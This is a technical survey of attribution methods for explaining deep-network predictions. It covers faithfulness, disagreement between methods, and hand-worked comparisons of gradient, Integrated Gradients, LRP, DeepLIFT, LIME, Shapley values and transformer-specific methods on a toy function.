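# Attribution methods for deep networks: surveys, taxonomies and empirical tests of faithfulness

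## What attribution methods claim and why their claims are hard to check

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for its part in that prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. A doctor might use the scores to see which region of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and a developer might use them to find out why a model made an error. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, most for deep neural networks. The methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and for an ordinary network nobody knows the correct scores to compare them with.

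### From a network's output to an attribution

A network that classifies images computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. An attribution method usually works on a single logit, such as the one for "dog". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore treats the model as a function $f$ that takes $d$ input numbers and returns one number. An attribution is then a vector of $d$ scores, one per input feature. If the input is an image, one can lay the scores over the pixels as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

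These attributions are local, so a map for one photograph may not apply to the next. They are also post hoc, because the method explains a finished model without changing it, whereas some researchers prefer to build models simple enough to read directly. Sarpong and Commey also warn that most attribution methods ignore how a change in one factor would cause changes in others. If a loan applicant's income actually rose, for example, the effect on the decision would depend on what else changed with it, such as her savings and debts.

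### Baselines and completeness

Measuring how much a feature contributed requires a comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from how people assign blame, by imagining the cause absent and asking how the outcome would differ. But a pixel always has some value, so it cannot be absent. The paper therefore defines an attribution relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline, which represents the absence of features. It suggests a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the baseline similarly, as an uninformative reference input that the model scores near zero.

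The choice of reference input matters. A black image, for example, represents the absence of a black dog poorly, because the dog's pixels hardly differ from it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, leave the choice to the user and suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use all zeros, the background of the images. For DNA sequences they use either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

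With a baseline in hand one can ask that the scores account for the whole change in the output. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$. If the "dog" logit is 9 for the photograph and 1 for the black image, the scores must add up to 8. Sundararajan and colleagues find this clearly desirable where the number itself matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. But completeness is one equation with $d$ unknowns. An attribution that put all 8 points on a single pixel in the corner would satisfy it.

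### A function with two inputs

A very small function shows how much completeness leaves open:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks. It returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider the function $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with the input $x = (1, 1)$ and the baseline $x' = (0, 0)$. At the baseline, $f$ equals $1 - 1 = 0$. With either input alone set to 1, it equals $1 - 0 = 1$. With both set to 1, it still equals 1, because ReLU turns $-1$ into 0. On zeros and ones, $f$ is therefore a logical "or". The output rises by 1 between the baseline and the input, and the credit for that increase has to be shared between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

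Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone from the full input leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that each should score 0. Adding either one alone to the baseline raises the output by the full 1, which suggests that each should score 1. Neither pair of scores is complete, since they sum to 0 and 2 rather than 1. Scores of 0.5 each are complete and symmetric. Giving all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$ is also complete, and can be justified by switching $x_1$ on first.

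Shrikumar and colleagues draw a small network with the same behaviour and call the problem saturation. One input has already pushed the output to its limit, so the other appears to do nothing. The same thing could happen in a large network, where either of a dog's ears might be enough for a high "dog" logit.

Anyone can compute all of this function's values by hand, but the right division of credit is still open to argument. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar case in the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for which two complete methods divide the credit differently, and they judged it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that scores have meaning only relative to the choices behind them, including the baseline.

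### Faithfulness and plausibility

A second difficulty with real networks is that people judge an attribution by whether it looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that much of the literature conflates. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes for the input, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

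A classifier trained on photographs in which dogs nearly always appear on lawns could learn a "dog" logit that depends on grass and hardly responds to the animal. It would still correctly label a photograph of a terrier on a lawn as "dog". If one attribution method highlighted the terrier in that photograph and another highlighted the lawn, most viewers would prefer the first heatmap. That heatmap would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the classifier's probable failure on a dog at the beach, which is what a developer most needs to know about. The second heatmap would be faithful, but a viewer could easily mistake its focus on the lawn for a bug in the method.

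Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this confusion when they looked for an experiment to rank methods. One existing test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. It works only if the object is what matters to the network, and sometimes the surroundings matter too. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, their method assigned some of the attribution to pixels on the leaf. They concluded that every empirical test they could think of could not distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and side effects of altering the input.

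Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the real basis for the prediction. In that case, a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model may be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it.

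Better user decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Their invented counterexample is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the model when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The ban on human judgement has an exception that experimenters have since used. Someone who deliberately builds a classifier that can rely only on grass knows what that classifier relies on.

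Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing work on testing faithfulness relies on three assumptions, and they leave open whether those assumptions are sound.

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should not jump about when the input barely changes.
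- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. This is the licence for erasing the words with the highest scores and watching whether the output changes.

The first assumption is doubtful, since two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return the same result. The third fails for the "or" function, where $x_1$ adds 1 to the output when $x_2$ is 0 and adds nothing when $x_2$ is 1. The contributions are therefore not independent, and an experimenter who erased one input at a time when both are 1 would conclude that neither matters.

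Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a long enough search will find an input on which it misleads. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or in a particular region of the input space. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and point out that an explanation can be faithful by one criterion and unfaithful by another.

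### How far the methods disagree

None of this would matter much in practice if the methods gave roughly the same scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured whether they do in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Because 24 thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down.

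Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also occupy the same position. If one method ranks age first, prior offences second and sex third, and another ranks prior offences first, age second and sex third, their feature agreement at $k = 3$ is 1 and their rank agreement is one third. Two more measures also require the signs of the scores to match. The remaining two compare whole rankings, one by Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

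They then compared six methods. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input many times and fit a simple linear model to the responses. The other four use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients (which accumulates gradients on the way from baseline to input). The data included criminal records from the COMPAS risk-scoring system, German credit applications, news sentences and photographs. Some of the main results:

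| Data and model | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | Rank correlation over all 7 features, 15 pairs of methods | Negative for multiple defendants in 14 of the 15 pairs |
| News sentences, recurrent network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words | Below 0.1 in most cases |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation of LIME and KernelSHAP over image segments | 0.8977 |
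| Photographs, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels | 0.001 |

The news figure overstates the disagreement, because rank agreement counts a word only if both methods give it the same rank. On the same sentences, the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. The two photograph figures are hard to compare because Krishna and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP only on segments and the gradient methods only on pixels. They suggest that the coarseness of the features explains the difference, which may be right, but the change of methods could also explain it.

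Later accounts have not always reported these numbers accurately. Sarpong and Commey, for example, say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5 across methods and tasks. Krishna and colleagues report no such median. They use 0.50 as the threshold below which they call a disagreement non-trivial.

On the COMPAS and credit data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature. The second also accounts for the size of the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. At least part of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things, so a conflict between two maps does not by itself show that either is wrong. Likewise, LIME and KernelSHAP work so similarly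 that their agreement on photographs is weak evidence that both are right.

Practitioners have little basis for choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (12 of them from the first round) pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, picked because they conflicted. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was offered, and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition (its plausibility). The paper's headline figure, that 86% rely on ad hoc rules or do not know how to resolve disagreements, comes from only 14 respondents. Seven used rules of thumb, five had no clear answer and two proposed a measure of fidelity to the model.

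Another approach is to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement while training the model. This may spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still all misdescribe the model.

### Evidence in place of a right answer

Without correct scores to compare against, researchers have turned to several other kinds of evidence.

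- Mathematical proofs can establish that a method has some property for every network in a class, or that no method can have certain properties together.
- In randomisation tests, experimenters scramble a network's weights or its training labels and see whether the attributions change.
- In removal tests they delete or replace features in the order of their scores and measure how the output moves.
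- Some experimenters construct the data or the model so that they know beforehand which features the prediction depends on.
- With language models, researchers can intervene on the words or on the network's internal activations and compare the effects with the scores.
- Studies with people measure whether attributions help anyone to do a task, which is evidence of usefulness more than of faithfulness.
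- Finally, researchers test the tests, for instance by comparing faithfulness metrics with one another, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* does for tabular data.

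## How the main families of methods compute their scores

Many attribution methods send a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the input, to score every feature at once. Others alter the input, run the network again and compare the outputs, without using its internal workings. The "or" function from above, $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, is simple enough that most of the methods can be worked out by hand. The calculations below all use the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

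### The gradient and its variants

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Very close to a given image, a network behaves almost like a linear function whose coefficients are given by the gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe how Simonyan and colleagues used this gradient to make saliency maps, taking the largest absolute value among the red, green and blue channels for each pixel. This requires one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output, so many later methods keep it.

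At $(1,1)$ the argument of the ReLU is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. A small change to either input leaves it negative, so the output stays at 1 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

This is another case of saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues give an even simpler one. Their function is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. The gradient at 2 is therefore 0, although $x$ is the only input and must be responsible for the whole change. In a large network, some features will be in flat regions like this and others will not, which they say is why gradient maps can highlight irrelevant parts of a photograph.

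A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a linear model of two investments, in which the final capital is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, is useful for deciding what to change, and here it shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying the gradient by the input shows how much each existing investment contributes to the final capital. If someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 comes from the first and \$10,000 from the second.

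For a linear model, the product of gradient and input is exact. For a network, it extrapolates the slope at $x$ down to zero, which fails if the slope changes on the way. At $(1,1)$ it gives $(1 \times 0,\ 1 \times 0) = (0,0)$. It takes the same amount of computation as the gradient. A pixel with value 0 always scores 0, whatever its role. The maps tend to look sharper, and *Robust Explainability* (2021) likens the multiplication to a model-independent filter that may reduce noise. Some of the sharpness may come from the input image itself, though Ancona and colleagues say it is unclear how much.

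Gradient maps of deep networks also look speckled, because the gradient can differ a lot between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad averages it over $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This takes $N$ times as much computation, and 50 copies is typical. It helps against noise but hardly at all against saturation. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each input, $x_1 + x_2$ would have to fall from 2 to below 1 before the function has any slope. That happens in about two draws out of ten thousand, so each input scores roughly 0.0002. Larger noise would bring the sum below 1 more often, but on a photograph it would also produce images unlike anything in the training data.

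### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients so that a plateau at the input could not wipe out the score. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient over the whole line, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

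In the one-input example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the entire change in the output.

For the "or" function, the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both partial derivatives are 1 while $1 - 2\alpha$ is positive, so until $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0 after that. Integrating them gives each input a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1 because integrating a function's gradient along a line always gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends.

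In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the sum within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires, one needs more points.

The main weakness is that the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. With a baseline of $(1,0)$ they are $(0,1)$, because only $x_2$ changes, and neither result is an error. The GradientSHAP variant averages over many baselines drawn from the data, which reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the user must still choose which data to draw from.

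The straight path used by Integrated Gradients is also a choice. Along the path from a black image to a photograph, everything brightens at the same rate, from the outline of a dog to the texture of its fur. Networks can react erratically to fine texture, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method accumulates these erratic gradients, which produces the speckle in its maps. Earlier methods used other paths. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features whose gradients are currently smallest. Some methods keep the intermediate images realistic by using a generative model, which must be trained first.

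Kim and colleagues instead use a singular value decomposition to separate the difference between the photograph and the baseline into layers, ordered by how much of the image each accounts for. Their path starts with the large layers, which usually hold the broad shapes, and ends with the small ones. This needs only one decomposition per image on top of the usual gradients. They note that the ordering is optimal for reconstructing the image but does not guarantee faithfulness. Completeness does not help in choosing between the paths, since the scores add up correctly along all of them.

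### DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation

When backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it looks at the number $z$ that entered the ReLU on the forward pass. If $z$ was positive, the backward signal $g$ passes through unchanged. If $z$ was negative, the signal stops there. DeconvNet ignores $z$ and lets the signal through only if $g$ itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both to be positive. The four possible cases look like this:

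| Forward input $z$ | Backward signal $g$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet was originally designed to show which pattern in an image excites a particular neuron. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, it returns the signal to the position of that value. According to Wang and colleagues, Springenberg and colleagues then built a network without max-pooling, found that DeconvNet did poorly on it, and devised Guided Backpropagation. Both methods need one backward pass, and Guided Backpropagation in particular produces crisp, attractive maps.

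Because both methods discard negative signals, neither can identify a feature that lowers the output, which Wang and colleagues call a clear drawback. The methods can also miss features that raise the output. In the "or" function, the ReLU enters with a minus sign, so the backward signal that reaches it is $-1$. Both methods discard that signal and give $(0,0)$ at every input, even though the true gradient at the baseline is $(1,1)$. They miss the inputs' effect because the inputs raise the output by turning off a neuron that was lowering it. Guided Backpropagation is also strangely insensitive to the network's weights, as discussed in a later section.

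### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, sends the output value itself backwards. The chosen output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own value. It passes this on to the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each contributed, those neurons do the same, and so on down to the input. Write $h_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $z_j = \sum_i h_i w_{ij} + b_j$ for the total that enters neuron $j$, including its bias $b_j$. The epsilon rule is then

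$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by something close to zero. The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[h_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [h_k w_{kj}]^+ + [b_j]^+}\, R_j$$

with $[u]^+ = \max(u, 0)$. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives contributions of 3, 2 and −1 and has a relevance of 4. The epsilon rule hands back 3, 2 and −1 (if $\epsilon$ is negligible). The z-plus rule splits the 4 in the ratio 3 to 2 and hands back 2.4, 1.6 and 0. Its maps are cleaner, but on a network with a positive output they cannot show evidence against the prediction. Between the two stands the $\alpha\beta$-rule, which weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives back the z-plus rule.

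LRP requires one forward and one backward pass. Any relevance assigned to the biases never reaches the input. For the "or" function at $(1,1)$, the ReLU returns 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant 1 at the front of the formula. That constant takes all the relevance, and both rules give the inputs $(0,0)$.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by working with differences. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much every neuron changed. At each nonlinearity $\phi$, the standard version (the Rescale rule) multiplies the backward signal by the average slope between the two states:

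$$\frac{\phi(z) - \phi(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

where $\bar z$ is the value at the baseline. In the "or" function $\bar z = 1$ and $z = -1$, so the ReLU fell from 1 to 0 while its argument fell by 2. The average slope is 0.5. Two minus signs cancel, each input has moved by 1, and the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. One large step has carried the method over the plateau, where Integrated Gradients needs many small ones.

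The shortcut fails when a network multiplies two signals, as the gates of an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) do. Ancona and colleagues use a product of two ReLUs to show that the scores no longer add up to the correct total, and they advise against this form of DeepLIFT for such networks. DeepLIFT and LRP can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, as discussed in the section on proofs.

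### Grad-CAM

The methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds $K$ activation maps $A_1, \dots, A_K$, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map, averages it over the grid to get one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps:

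$$\omega_k = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k}\right), \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k A_k\right)$$

Grad-CAM's final ReLU keeps only the regions that favour the class. Grad-CAM extends an older technique, CAM, which worked only for networks with a particular pooling layer before the output. It removes that restriction by using gradients to compute the weights.

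Grad-CAM takes little computation, since the backward pass covers only the last layers, but its maps are coarse. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the last maps for a 224-pixel photograph are 7 by 7 grids, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and one has to enlarge the map to lay it over the picture. Averaging the gradients over each map also gives the map a single weight, even if its pattern raises the class score in one corner and lowers it in another. To recover the detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backpropagation map. Grad-CAM then supplies only the location, and the fine edges all come from Guided Backpropagation and have its defects.

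### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Occlusion is the most direct method of all. One removes a feature, runs the network again and records the drop:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to its baseline value})$$

At $(1,1)$ this gives $x_1$ a score of $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$. The score for $x_2$ is also 0, because in each case the remaining input keeps the output at 1.

Removing features one at a time takes one forward pass per feature, and a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey patch across the image instead of removing single pixels. The result depends heavily on the size of the patch. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches. If either of a dog's ears is enough to keep the "dog" logit high, only a patch that covers both will reveal that the ears matter. A grey patch may also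 make the image unlike anything the network saw in training, a problem discussed in the section on removal tests.

RISE removes many features together and at random. It covers the image with $N$ random masks $m_k$, each of which leaves any given pixel visible with probability $p$, and averages the outputs over the masks that left the pixel visible:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_k)\, m_{k,i}$$

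where $\odot$ is multiplication pixel by pixel. The masks are coarse random grids, enlarged to the size of the image, and a good map takes thousands of them. For the "or" function with $p = 0.5$, two of the four possible masks leave $x_1$ visible, and the output is 1 under both. The scores are therefore $(1,1)$. These are average outputs, not differences, so they do not sum to anything useful. An irrelevant third input would score 0.75, the average of $f$ over all four masks. One can compare the scores of two pixels, but a high score alone means little.

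The main obstacle for this kind of method is the number of forward passes it needs. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) presents one that draws on statistical sensitivity analysis and spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling would. Fel reports that it takes half the computing time of the best earlier method.

LIME also runs the network on masked inputs, usually with whole image segments or words switched on and off. It then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the coefficients as scores:

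$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_d} \; \sum_k \pi(m_k) \Big( f(x_{m_k}) - a_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i m_{k,i} \Big)^2$$

Here $x_{m_k}$ is the input after replacing the segments that mask $m_k$ leaves out, and $\pi$ gives more weight to masks that keep most of the input. There is usually also a penalty to keep the number of non-zero coefficients small.

LIME's weak point is the choice of $\pi$. If all four masks of the "or" function have equal weight, the best fit has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. If the full input instead has weight 1, each mask with one input missing has weight 0.5, and the empty mask has weight 0.1, both coefficients drop to 0.2. They approach zero as the weight of the empty mask does. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general objection that nothing guarantees that LIME's neighbourhood extends beyond the flat part of the function. They add that fitting such a model for every pixel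 of an image would take a lot of computation, which is one reason to use segments.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could arrive. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present,

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

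where $N$ is now the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For the "or" function there are two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, $x_1$ adds nothing. The average for each is $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$.

The exact sum needs the output for all $2^d$ subsets. That is about a million for 20 features, which Sarpong and Commey give as the practical limit. Beyond it one has to sample. KernelSHAP does so with the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights that make the coefficients come out as Shapley values. A mask $m$ with $|m|$ features present gets the weight

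$$\pi(m) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|m|}\,|m|\,(d - |m|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the fit must be exact at both, which amounts to completeness. For the "or" function, that fixes $a_0 = 0$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. The function outputs 1 for each of the two remaining masks, and the best fit is again $(0.5, 0.5)$. The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every mask and an estimate when it uses only a sample.

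Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is a harder problem than computation time. One option is to insert baseline values, which is simple but creates combinations that may never occur in reality. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts the scores. The alternative is to average over the real data that share the features still present, which is difficult to estimate and can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Knowing $x_2$ then predicts the output just as well, so $x_2$ receives half of the credit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent.

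### What the scores measure, and when methods coincide

The differing scores at $(1,1)$ are all correct, each for its own question:

| Method | Scores | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if this input moves slightly? |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | How much would the output lose if this input went to zero and the current slope held all the way? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | How much does the output drop if this input alone goes? |
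| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | As all inputs grow together from the baseline, how much of the rise comes through this one? |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does adding this input raise the output, averaged over all orders? |
| RISE | (1, 1) | What is the average output while this input is visible? |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here only because the function treats its two inputs alike. Any method that is complete and gives equal inputs equal scores must give each 0.5. The two methods give different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it alone determines the output, and Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$. For Shapley values, adding either input alone leaves the minimum at 0 and adding the second raises it to 1, whichever order they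 come in, so the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Someone who wants to know which input limited the output will prefer the Integrated Gradients scores, while someone who regards both inputs as indispensable will prefer the Shapley values.

Other methods agree because they perform the same calculation. Ancona and colleagues rewrote LRP with the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT as ordinary backpropagation with a different factor at each nonlinearity $\phi$. Backpropagation multiplies by the slope $\phi'(z)$, LRP by the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, and DeepLIFT by the average slope given above. The last step multiplies the result by $x_i$, or by $x_i - x_i'$ for DeepLIFT. Several equivalences between methods follow from this shared form.

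- For a ReLU, $\phi(z)/z$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, just like the slope. So epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided that $\epsilon$ is negligible and the biases keep their share of the relevance. Sarpong and Commey state this only for networks without biases, which is narrower than it needs to be.
- If a network has no biases and its nonlinearities satisfy $\phi(0) = 0$, a zero input leaves every neuron at zero. Epsilon-LRP then equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.
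- If both conditions hold, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline joins them. Without biases, halving the input halves every signal in the network and switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the line. The "or" function has two constants in it, which is why the methods differ there.
- For a linear model, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all coincide if the baseline is zero, and so do Shapley values.

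Epsilon-LRP and gradient times input are equivalent on a ReLU network, so a developer who runs both learns nothing from their agreement. The equivalence does not hold for the sigmoid, which returns 0.5 at zero, so that at $z = 0.01$ the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids, apparently because such ratios concentrated the relevance on a few features. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are not equivalent in general, but in the same experiments their results were very close except on the LSTM.

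### Vision transformers

Most of these methods date from when image networks were convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, called a token. In every layer, self-attention replaces each token with a weighted sum over all tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. After a few layers, the token that started as the dog's ear carries information from the whole image. An extra token, the class token, collects the information the final classifier uses.

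Methods that only run the network, such as occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP, work on a transformer without modification. So do the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation suits transformers less well because they mostly use a smooth relative of the ReLU that has no clear on and off states. Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, which software usually supplies by arranging the patch tokens of a late layer in their original positions. Attention weights, when used as the attribution, leave out everything that happens to a token between attention steps. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) call them a partial and insufficient cue in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*.

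LRP needed substantial changes to work on transformers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) names two obstacles to conserving relevance from layer to layer. One is self-attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a step computes $uv$, gradient times input assigns $uv$ to both $u$ and $v$, so the total is twice the step's output. The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Scaling the token by a positive constant doesn't change the result, so gradient times input sums to zero and the relevance is lost.

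One remedy is to treat the attention weights, the means and the standard deviations as constants. Each of these steps is then linear, and the usual rules apply. The resulting map explains the prediction given the attention weights, but not why the weights took those values. AttnLRP (2024) adds rules for sending relevance through the attention weights as well. A later section covers its use on language models.

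*Playing the Network Backward* keeps the constants and changes the way relevance spreads. It describes the backward pass as a large number of random paths from the output to the input. At each neuron a path is more likely to continue to the neurons that contributed more, and a patch's score depends on how many paths end there. With the standard setting this reproduces the $\alpha\beta$-rule exactly. A parameter called temperature then allows one to concentrate the paths on the strongest contributions. The authors compared methods on 565 photographs with a transformer called ViT-B/16, after tuning each method to place its scores on the object:

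| Method | Seconds per image | Share of attribution inside the object's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 1.12 | 0.517 |
| KernelSHAP, 80 segments | 6.71 | 0.565 |
| AttnLRP | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| Random paths, low temperature | 0.17 | 0.711 |

The timings are a fair guide to how much computation each family needs. KernelSHAP took over 300 times as long as the gradient, even though it used only 2,208 of the $2^{80}$ possible masks. The last column has the same weakness as the box test described earlier, because the network may rely on the surroundings. In a test that removed pixels in order of their scores, AttnLRP did better than the new method, and the paper concedes that sharper paths may remove background evidence that the network used.

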